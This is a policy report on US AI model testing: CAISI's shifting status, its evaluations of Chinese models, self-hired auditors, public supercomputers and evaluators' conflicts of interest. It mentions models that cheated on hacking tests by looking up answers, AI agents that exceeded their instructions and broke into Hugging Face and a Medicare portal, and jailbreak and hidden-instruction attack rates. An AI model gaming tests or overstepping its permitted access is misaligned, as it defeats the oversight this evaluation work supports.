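The director who took over the office after the April dismissal resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In the autumn the office took its third name in three years. No statute establishes the office, so an administration can change its name, duties and chain of command without approval from Congress.

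The informal reporting line to the White House adds to this uncertainty. A formal order would at least state who can give the office instructions and on what subjects. Without one, Congress would find it hard to tell whether a finding had changed before publication, or why another was never published.

The administration denies that it is weakening CAISI. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were carrying out Trump's AI agenda and "working closely together". Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science official, told Congress in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". In January he had called putting the office into law an important part of the administration's agenda, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But he wanted it to focus on setting standards, which NIST has long done for other technologies.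 If the office only wrote standards, it could still know little about unreleased models, even with permanent status and ample funding.

### Whether closeness brings influence

Supporters of closer ties between CAISI and the White House can point to the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models. CAISI's ties were weaker then, and its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. A CAISI report might have mattered more if the office's head had taken part in the discussions.

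Britain's experience partly supports this argument. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director since September 2025 is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer finds that the institute appears to have more influence across government than CAISI does.

But UK AISI also has more money and staff than CAISI, so its influence may owe little to its connections. It has also become well known for its results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that it reported only in classified settings, but outsiders cannot give it credit for those.

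The office's closeness to the White House is more dangerous if its findings aren't published. Publication forces officials to answer findings they dislike, which they could otherwise ignore without anyone knowing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A law could let the office work closely with the White House and still require it to publish unclassified findings by a fixed date.

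### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. It was told to do so in the AI Action Plan, which also aimed to keep the United States ahead of China. This raises the questions of whether the tests were fair and whether politics affected which results the government released.

The competitive message was strongest in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the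 announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by the open-source developer Hartford, calls the evaluation a political "hit piece" and objects that there is no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the models. CAISI's key findings do not claim that there is. They concern performance, cost, weak security, censorship and growing use. CAISI also used DeepSeek's most secure model for the security comparisons, which favored the Chinese company. The complaint is fairer when applied to Lutnick's statement, which went well beyond what the benchmarks measured.

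Later reports were more restrained and included results that an administration seeking dominance might not have welcomed. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025 and published scores showing that it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics benchmarks. CAISI also reviewed its own test logs and found that GPT-5 had three times solved a hacking exercise by looking up the answer online, and that OpenAI's o3 had done so once. It found no such cases among the Chinese models it checked.

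CAISI gives the clearest account of its methods in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, published the model's weights in June, so CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of the company's published scores. It then compared the model with American ones on public benchmarks and on tests CAISI had not published.

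GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by much more on a private CAISI test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test that asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, they scored 42 and 78. The tests measure different skills, which may partly explain why the gaps differ, but a model may also have seen the public problems in training. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of two recent Anthropic models. CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Anthropic model on a test that GLM-5.2 could not have seen.

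The report also covers GLM-5.2's strengths. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. Its hacking skill was similar to an American model's from four months earlier. In an April test, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. If CAISI only wanted to flatter American industry, it would have had little reason to report the four-month figure.

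In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the safeguards of American models with the filters that companies add to their public services, but tested the Chinese models without any filters that the Chinese companies' own services might add. Testing without those filters is right for a business that downloads the weights and runs the model itself. It may be too harsh for one that uses the Chinese company's service, where CAISI warns that results could differ.

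In July UK AISI and CAISI tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and published their results a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers note that the network had no active defenders and that their overall estimate of the model's hacking skill rested on a single benchmark. British participation makes political slanting less likely, because a second government would have had to agree to it.

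CAISI's measurements therefore look sound, and the weakness is in which results reach the public. Its detailed reports describe how Chinese models fail and include American models mainly for comparison. Anyone relying on the public record could conclude that the dangerous models are Chinese, although American AI agents carried out the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The tests also covered hacking skill, censorship and resistance to attackers, none of which shows whether a model would exceed its instructions without an attacker's help.

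The two governments also have more secure access to these Chinese models than to American ones. Once a company publishes its weights, it cannot take them back if a tester reports poor results. CAISI needed OpenAI's and Anthropic's cooperation to test their models with safeguards switched off, and either company could refuse next time.

### Auditors whom the developers hire

The White House accord of September 29 relies on each company to monitor its own models, with an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee checking the results. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so an auditor could in principle see training, which CAISI mostly does not.

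The accord leaves the auditor's job largely undefined. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, and that it names no agency to supervise the companies and no penalty for failure. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common testing method. A company could therefore comply by hiring a lenient auditor and showing it a summary instead of giving it full access to the training logs.

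The companies' auditors are at a distance from ministers, but they depend on their clients for money and access. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what evaluation firms see and stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing still plays if the largest companies set up their own evaluations. One role could be for a public institute to check a sample of the auditors' work, but the accord does not provide for that.

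The timetable agreed on December 3 is tight. CNA reports that the companies "aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day, December 31, would leave at most a month for the audit before that meeting. January 31 is also the deadline for minimum internal standards, so some committees may be reviewing compliance with rules only days old. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due 12 days later, too soon to draw on much evidence from the audits.

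The accord's text, printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Proposals to strengthen public testing

The Federation of American Scientists' plan to use federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside assessors would add staff and expertise that developers do not pay for. The candidates also include centers at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, two non-profits that work for the government. The plan borrows its procedure from FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services. But the Pentagon would appoint the assessors, and many of the candidates already work for the agencies that run the hacking benchmark. The assessors would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the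 NSA, whose judgments they would be checking.

The most advanced bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, before the office changed its name. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, the most a House budget rule allowed, according to Transformer. Its sponsor, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. The law would make it harder for a future president to abolish the office, but developers could still refuse to give it access to their models.

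Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan went further in a June draft, the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorize $100 million a year and require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. It would move the center out of NIST and have it license the firms that audit frontier models. Every large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor, though it would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. This would address the accord's main gap, because the government would decide who is fit to audit. Most Democrats opposed the draft's plan to override some state AI laws, and it had little chance of passing in the current Congress.

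The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill from February, would also establish the center in law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the bill would require audits of temporary fellows, a safeguard for an office some of whose experts are on loan.

Mahmood supports a permanent center funded at $50 million to $100 million a year, partly so that later administrations cannot give it a political mission he dislikes. He also wants it to be a "front door" through which companies ask the government for help, including with deregulation. This role would bring the center useful information, since companies talk more freely to an office that helps them. It would also require the people who test a company's models to advocate for that company.

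Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. The Defense Department has classified computers and weapons experts, but it also buys from the developers, so moving the center there would create a conflict of interest that a civilian tester avoids.

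## National laboratories and public supercomputers

The Energy Department seems a better place for the center. It has national security resources and, as Transformer notes, a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and its laboratories run several of the world's fastest public computers. But these computers can help officials understand frontier AI only if officials have a model to run on them and are free to examine it closely.

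A government can use its own machines to study frontier AI in four ways, which need very different amounts of hardware and staff.

| Use | Chips | People | What a developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a developer's model for government staff | A few dozen for one copy, thousands for a large workforce | A computing team, with help from company engineers | The weights |
| Stress-testing a model with secret knowledge | A few dozen | A small team of cleared specialists | The weights, or access to the model in a secure setting |
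| Studying an open-weight model in depth | Hundreds | Dozens of researchers and engineers | Nothing, once it has published the weights |
| Training a public model | Thousands for a modest model, 100,000 or more for one at the frontier | Probably hundreds | Nothing |

These are rough estimates. The firmest is the number of chips for frontier training, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on an Oracle cluster with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to *NVIDIA and Oracle Expand NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Multi-Gigawatt Scale*, a press release on Investing News Network. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that the computing for studying existing models would cost millions of dollars a year. Renting 300 chips all year would cost about $6.6 million, assuming $2.50 an hour per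 chip.

### Companies own most of the computing power

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from less than 40 percent to about 80 percent between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. At those growth rates, the largest public machine would have about 12 percent of the performance of the largest company machine by the end of 2026.

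Pilz and colleagues used public sources and estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably higher than in their data. According to a newer figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That figure excludes xAI and all other companies.

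The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, is an incomplete guide to AI computing capacity. Owners enter their machines voluntarily, and Colossus is missing from the top ten. The ranking also measures the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, whereas AI training mostly uses lower precision. In November 2026 China's LineShine ranked first, followed by three American laboratory machines (El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora) and Europe's JUPITER Booster, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*.

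The Energy Department's newest machine, Lux, opened to scientists at Oak Ridge that month and ranked 14th. It has more than 4,000 AMD chips built largely for AI. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, Lux can perform up to 20 exaflops (20 billion billion calculations a second) at a low precision suited to training. In March 2025, Colossus could perform ten times as many calculations a second at a higher precision.

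The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes two much bigger machines for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Equinox with 10,000 Nvidia chips and Solstice with 100,000. E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* reported that Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but that the department gave no cost or delivery date for Solstice. In June 2026, Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both as "in the planning stages". When Lux opened in November, Oak Ridge called it the first major addition to the department's computers for its AI science program, which suggests that Equinox was not yet running.

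Other governments have less computing power available. Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025, AI supercomputers in the European Union, public and private together, had about one-seventeenth of the computing power of those in the United States. They describe Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, as marginal in AI.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that OpenAI presented the agreement as part of its effort to work with the Trump administration. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network,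 where it was running OpenAI's o3 model by late August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

The laboratories learn how the model performs on secret work and can keep records of how they used it. They also have some experience of assessing models. insideHPC's *Los Alamos and OpenAI Partner on National Security* (2025) reports that Los Alamos had earlier worked with OpenAI on AI safety and tested the reasoning of its o1 model. But the laboratories learn nothing about a model's training by using the finished product, as is also true of the Pentagon with Claude.

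Running a model on Venado requires putting its weights there. In principle, researchers could then record the model's internal activity as it runs, which a customer using it over the internet cannot do. Whether they are allowed to depends on the contract. OpenAI's agreement was mainly about giving scientists a tool.

### What the nuclear agency knew and Anthropic did not

The government's clearest advantage over a developer is in nuclear weapons. Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether Claude's answers would help someone build a bomb, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, has that knowledge but had no frontier model of its own. The two worked together in five steps:

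1. In April 2024 NNSA specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which means trying to make it misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. They worked in a top secret setting, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.
2. After about a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
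3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign, much as a spam filter sorts email.
4. The two sides then had to check the classifier without sharing user conversations or nuclear secrets. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated more than 300 artificial ones, and sent the agency the classifier's verdicts. The NNSA checked them, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.
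5. By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports.

Anthropic reported that in the tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. Since the only errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless conversations would have a one in five chance of flagging none of 80. But at that 2 percent rate, 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics would produce 2,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attempts to build a bomb.

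The classifier raised some false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic corrected this with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together and takes the context into account. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

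The public knows less about the NNSA's tests of Claude than about the classifier. In November 2024, Firstpost reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the results. Secrecy is easier to defend here than for most tests, since a list of dangerous answers could help a bomb maker. But without the results, outsiders cannot tell how much nuclear help the models gave before Anthropic added the classifier.

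The NNSA still depended on Anthropic for the model, and Anthropic decides whether to keep the classifier running. But the agency did not have to take the developer's word on how dangerous an answer was, because its specialists could read the answer and judge for themselves. Governments have no similar advantage in assessing loss of control. No agency is known to have secret knowledge about why AI agents exceed their instructions, and even an expert cannot tell from one answer whether a model would do so. The nearest equivalent is probably the NSA's knowledge of how skilled intruders hide in a network, which could help testers design better traps for agents.

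### Studying open models and training public ones

Researchers at a laboratory with an open-weight model can record its internal activity, remove its safeguards, retrain it, or run it through the same situation thousands of times without the developer's permission. One team could secretly train a copy to hide a forbidden behavior and then ask another team to find the behavior. If the second team failed, officials would know not to rely too heavily on the same methods when testing closed models.

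Open models are less useful for explaining how a particular developer's agents came to misbehave. The company that trained an open model usually keeps its training logs and much of its data private, so a laboratory can see what the model does but may not be able to find the part of its training that caused the behavior. Recent Chinese open models have also been several months behind American ones in CAISSI's tests.

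A government that trained its own model would have all those records. Its researchers could pause training halfway, save a copy of the model, change one part of the training and compare the results. This is the most independent but also the most expensive way to study frontier AI. The Federation of American Scientists says creating an industry-scale model from scratch costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It suggests a public laboratory could instead train smaller models for its experiments.

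Some public machines may be powerful enough to train a large model. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest reported training runs needed. El Capitan had 22 percent of Colossus's performance in early 2025, so it could in principle have handled such a run if Livermore had used it for nothing else for months. But this estimate leaves out the experiments that developers do before the final run. Livermore also needs the machine for its nuclear weapons work, which no director would readily set aside to train an AI model.

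The Energy Department plans to train models, and says Equinox and Solstice will let scientists "develop and train new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". Both systems are part of the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. According to Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who quotes the order, it calls for a platform that combines laboratory supercomputers with secure cloud computing and can support large-scale training.

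This goal determines how scientists use the machines. AMD named three Genesis projects with time on Lux, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. One designs fusion power plants, another builds models for materials and manufacturing, and the third forecasts river flows. Scientists who train a model to predict river flows learn little about whether an AI agent would copy files it was told to leave alone. Some of the program's 297 first-year projects may study how models behave, however.

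### Who controls the public machines

Oak Ridge runs Lux under a lease, according to Georgia Tourassi, who heads the laboratory's computing work and spoke to GovCIO. AMD paid part of the cost and supplied the chips. Half of Lux's 3.5 million annual node-hours (a node-hour is one server running for one hour) go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half go to AMD and paying users.

AMD is not one of the companies whose frontier models officials most need to study, and Oak Ridge operates the machine, so AMD would have little chance to interfere with a test. It has a commercial interest in developers training ever larger models, because they buy chips to do so. The bigger problem is probably that control researchers would have to compete for computing time with projects that fit the program's purpose better. Keeping 40 of Lux's servers, or 320 chips, busy all year would use 350,000 node-hours,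 a fifth of the Genesis share.

Lux would also be unsuitable for some of the work. Its security controls allow export-controlled data, but nuclear red teaming needs a classified system like the one the NNSA used. A developer might refuse to put an unreleased model on a computer that other companies can rent.

The companies behind Solstice have closer ties to the developers. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, and Oracle ran the cluster. If Argonne published a damaging finding about an OpenAI model, it would embarrass an important customer of both companies. That need not influence the laboratory if the government controls the machine and its schedule. But the department describes the arrangement only as "shared investments and shared computing power", and Glenn K. Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be, or what research it was for.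 Any contract should state how much computing time the laboratory controls and bar the companies from taking that time back because of a finding.

Some other support for Genesis would be easier to withdraw. By July 2026, members of its consortium had promised more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The total includes computing credits and access to AI models as well as money. These contributions are useful to scientists who want a good model for research, but much less useful to officials investigating a model.

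Renting computers from a cloud company would be quicker than building them, and Oracle was due to give the department's researchers some capacity immediately. A laboratory can study an open model on rented computers, as CAISSI did when it ran a Chinese model on cloud servers it controlled. Renting doesn't give the cloud company any say over the results, but some companies that sell computing power, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop their own models. A laboratory studying those models would be better off renting from another company.

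### The case for a national AI laboratory

A new institution could make understanding AI models its main job, which the existing science laboratories do not. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The laboratory would study how to measure models, assess their security, work on interpretability and control, and answer urgent questions from officials.

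The argument for the proposal is largely about pay. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the limit on most federal salaries, and senior researchers earn five times the limit or more. An FFRDC can pay more than the civil service. It could also attract researchers who are willing to earn less than in industry if they can publish and choose difficult scientific problems. The Federation notes that many leading industry researchers have sought university posts for this freedom, despite much lower salaries.

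The small version of the laboratory would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times CAISI's appropriation. For the full version, the Federation points to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That budget is less than 2 percent of the estimated $7 billion cost of Colossus's hardware.

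The Federation rightly notes that existing laboratories have other priorities. The Software Engineering Institute works on defense, and the Energy Department's laboratories mainly use AI to advance science. But the NNSA's work with Anthropic shows that an existing laboratory system can take on a new kind of testing when it has the right specialists. Expanding that work might be quicker than setting up a new laboratory. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, so if Commerce gave notice in December 2026, the new laboratory would open around the middle of 2028.

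The laboratory's independence would also depend on its instructions. The Federation wants it to provide "objective analysis", but also to help make American companies the trusted source of AI around the world. CAISI already has the same conflict. The sponsor could also interfere. The Energy Department tightened oversight of its own centers after concerns about how it managed them, and critics then complained of micromanagement. An expert panel that the Federation cites advises sponsors to set the goals and let the laboratory choose the projects.

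Another objection, which hardware trends support, is that a public laboratory will always be behind the companies. Since mid-2024 the record for the power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Solstice, which has not opened yet, would have about as many chips as a cluster that OpenAI has already used to train a model. A government that tried to build the world's best model would probably waste a lot of money.

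A laboratory that wants to examine a developer's model needs only enough chips to run it. The NNSA contributed nuclear knowledge that more chips could not have given Anthropic. Studying open models also takes far less hardware than training a frontier model, so the growing gap between public and private supercomputers matters mainly to governments that want to train one themselves.

A laboratory that could study only open models would still discover some dangers late. Suppose a control problem appears only once models reach a certain level of skill, and open models reach that level eight months after closed ones. The laboratory would first see the problem eight months late, when companies might already be using the affected closed models. If control problems instead develop gradually, with mild signs in weaker models, the laboratory could study those signs in time. Nobody yet knows which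 pattern is more common.

Early access to closed models would remove most of this delay, but the Federation's plan relies on cooperation with industry for that.

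## Staff who come from the developers

Every government office that tests AI models needs researchers as well as access to the models, and a national AI laboratory would too. Many of the best candidates work, or used to work, for the companies whose models they would examine. The independence paradox is that hiring them adds skill but may weaken independence.

The argument has three premises:

1. Judging frontier AI takes recent experience of building or testing it.
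2. People gain that experience almost only at developers.
3. People who have worked at a developer keep ties to it, such as shares, friends and hopes of going back.

Each of the three premises is only partly true. If all three were fully true, an agency's most skilled staff would also have the closest ties to the companies it tests.

### How far the premises hold

Whether a tester needs frontier experience depends on the danger being tested. The nuclear specialists who tested Claude could tell whether an answer would help someone make a bomb without knowing how to build a language model. Frontier experience is more useful in testing for loss of control. If an agent copies files it was told to leave alone, someone has to work out whether its training rewarded that behavior or the test was badly designed, and a person who has watched training runs go wrong will do this faster.

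Developers are the main source of such experience, though people from elsewhere also bring useful skills. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named five new leaders for the institute in April 2024, and only Paul Christiano's biography listed a job at a developer. The others included a former DARPA program manager and a Stanford political scientist. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that most AI security expertise is outside government, spread across companies, universities, federally funded research centers, non-profits and independent researchers.

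Once OpenAI gave them enough transcripts, the non-profit investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked out what hundreds of agents had been doing. But some of the non-profits' expertise also comes from the developers. Christiano ran a team at OpenAI before he started the testing project that became part of METR. Academics can study open-weight models in depth, but they rarely see a frontier training run.

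An agency can also train its own people. An official who had spent two years testing models from every major developer could compare those models better than someone who had worked for only one company. She would still know little about how the companies trained them. Her experience would also make her more valuable to the developers, so even if she had no ties to them when the agency hired her, she might leave to work for one.

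The third premise treats very different ties alike. A former employee can quickly sell her shares if there is a market for them, but friendships with former colleagues are harder to give up. Some people leave on bad terms. Outsiders have ties too. OpenAI, for example, has given METR free computing credits.

### Ways into government

| Route | Who usually pays | Tie that may remain |
|---|---|---|
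| Direct hire | The government | Shares, friends, hope of returning to industry |
| Detailee from a university or non-profit | The home institution, often repaid by the agency | A job to go back to |
| Exchange with a company | The company | A current employer |
| US Tech Force | The government | A likely career in industry afterwards |
| Privately funded fellowship | A donor or the fellowship organization | The funder's priorities |

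Staff whom the government hires directly keep the fewest formal ties to the developers. The White House reported having hired 250 AI practitioners across the government by October 2024, according to Lawfare, a law and security publication. But new federal employees usually serve a trial period during which managers can dismiss them more easily, and Fortune (2025) reported that most staff at the AI Safety Institute were still in theirs in February 2025. That month the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees in their trial period. A researcher who might lose her government job within a year has good reason to stay on good terms with her old company.

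Detailees usually come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow people from universities, other governments and some non-profits for up to two years, with a possible extension. Ben Buchanan took leave from Georgetown University this way to advise President Biden on AI. He told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner's article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, also reports a complaint that wealthy donors were gaining influence over policy.

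The Act does not cover employees of ordinary companies. The Pentagon has a separate exchange program that does, and the company keeps paying its employee during the exchange. The law on that program bars these employees from seeing trade secrets or other non-public information of commercial value to their employer. This protection is sensible, but it would keep a developer's employee from seeing much of the evidence in a test of a rival's model.

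The Tech Force, launched in 2025, places technologists in federal jobs for a limited time. In June 2026, Trump ordered the federal personnel office to use it to expand cybersecurity hiring. Horizon started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship the same month to place technical and policy experts in federal offices quickly. These programs bring in people who might never apply for a permanent post, but who already expect to leave.

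### What public service costs

The limit on most federal salaries in 2026 was just under $200,000. At the industry salaries that the Federation of American Scientists cites, two years in government would cost a new PhD about $400,000 in lost pay and a senior researcher about $1.6 million, not counting any shares they gave up. At the senior industry salary, CAISI's entire $10 million appropriation would pay for about ten people.

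The pay gap between government and industry affects officials' independence in two ways. It makes them likely to return to industry, and an official who expects to do so may hesitate to offend potential employers. But it also affects who applies. Someone who accepts an 80 percent pay cut to test models probably cares more about the dangers than her average former colleague.

### An evaluator with shares in the company she tests

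Suppose Rivera leaves a developer for the American testing unit. She has $400,000 of shares in the developer, which have vested, so she owns them outright. The developer is still a private company. A month after Rivera joins the unit, the developer submits a new model for testing.

A federal criminal statute forbids executive branch employees to work "personally and substantially" on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. A test of one company's model is a particular matter. A test that could delay the model's release probably would directly affect the company's share price, while a routine measurement of a minor skill might not. A careful ethics official would tell Rivera to stay out of both kinds of test until she had dealt with the shares.

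Rivera could sell her shares in the developer. If it were listed on a stock exchange, she could sell quickly, and she could keep up to $15,000 worth and still run the test. That exemption does not cover private companies, whose employees can often sell shares only when the company arranges or permits it. The developer would therefore help decide when Rivera was free to test it. The government can let her postpone the tax on the sale.

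She could also recuse herself from the test, but an office as small as CAISI might have nobody else who knew the developer's methods. She might have to recuse herself from tests of rival models too, because a harsh finding about a competitor could raise the value of her shares.

Finally, the official responsible for Rivera's appointment can grant a waiver that lets her take part, if he first determines in writing that her interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. If a bad result reduced the company's value by 5 percent, she would lose $20,000. That is about a tenth of a year's federal pay, which would be hard to call trivial.

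Even if she sold everything on her first day, a separate ethics rule would normally bar her from matters involving her former employer for a year, unless the agency authorized her to take part. The period is two years if the company gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 because she was joining the government. The criminal statute also covers any company with which she is negotiating for a job, so she would have to step aside once talks began, but it doesn't cover an unspoken hope of returning.

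Staff who leave a developer before their shares vest lose the shares, which removes their financial tie to the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026, told Axios that he left two months before his equity would have vested and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano had possible ties to AI developers when he became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models do what people intend. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body that helps its directors balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. He gave up that position before joining the government.

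The public complaint was about the third tie, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Before Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff had threatened to resign because they feared his links to the movement would damage the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, though he understood why scientists who were used to careful measurement might worry about a program to test for hypothetical risks.

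Christiano's critics did not expect him to be soft on OpenAI. Many critics of effective altruism say its concern with the end of humanity distracts from present harms such as bias, so they would expect him to exaggerate the risk of losing control of AI. VentureBeat published its report before he started work, so it could not show that he had distorted any finding.

A later case offers some evidence of how the institute treated Anthropic. After the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed its models to deal with the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, which led to further fixes before the models' release on July 1. Christiano was still CAISI's head of AI safety that summer, according to Transformer. Axios does not say who in CAISI made the decision, but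 an office inclined to favor Anthropic would have found it easier to accept the first fixes.

### Collin Burns

Burns had worked at OpenAI and had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024 when the Commerce Department picked him to run CAISI. He lost the job in April 2026 after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House asked him to resign when it realized he had worked for Anthropic. At the time, the government and Anthropic were fighting in court over the Pentagon contract.

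A Commerce official gives a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying that the department decided to move in another direction while Burns was still completing the paperwork for his new job. The department did not publicly accuse him of bias. In August, Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce for its specific reasons.

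The appointment raised a reasonable concern, because ethics rules would normally have kept Burns out of decisions involving Anthropic for a year, and Anthropic was one of the office's most important subjects. But the reported reason for his departure was hostility to the company, not a conflict of interest. An ethics rule would limit the influence of any interest Burns still had in Anthropic, and would apply equally to someone from OpenAI or Google. Burns held the job for four days, too short a time to affect any finding, so his case is not evidence for or against bias.

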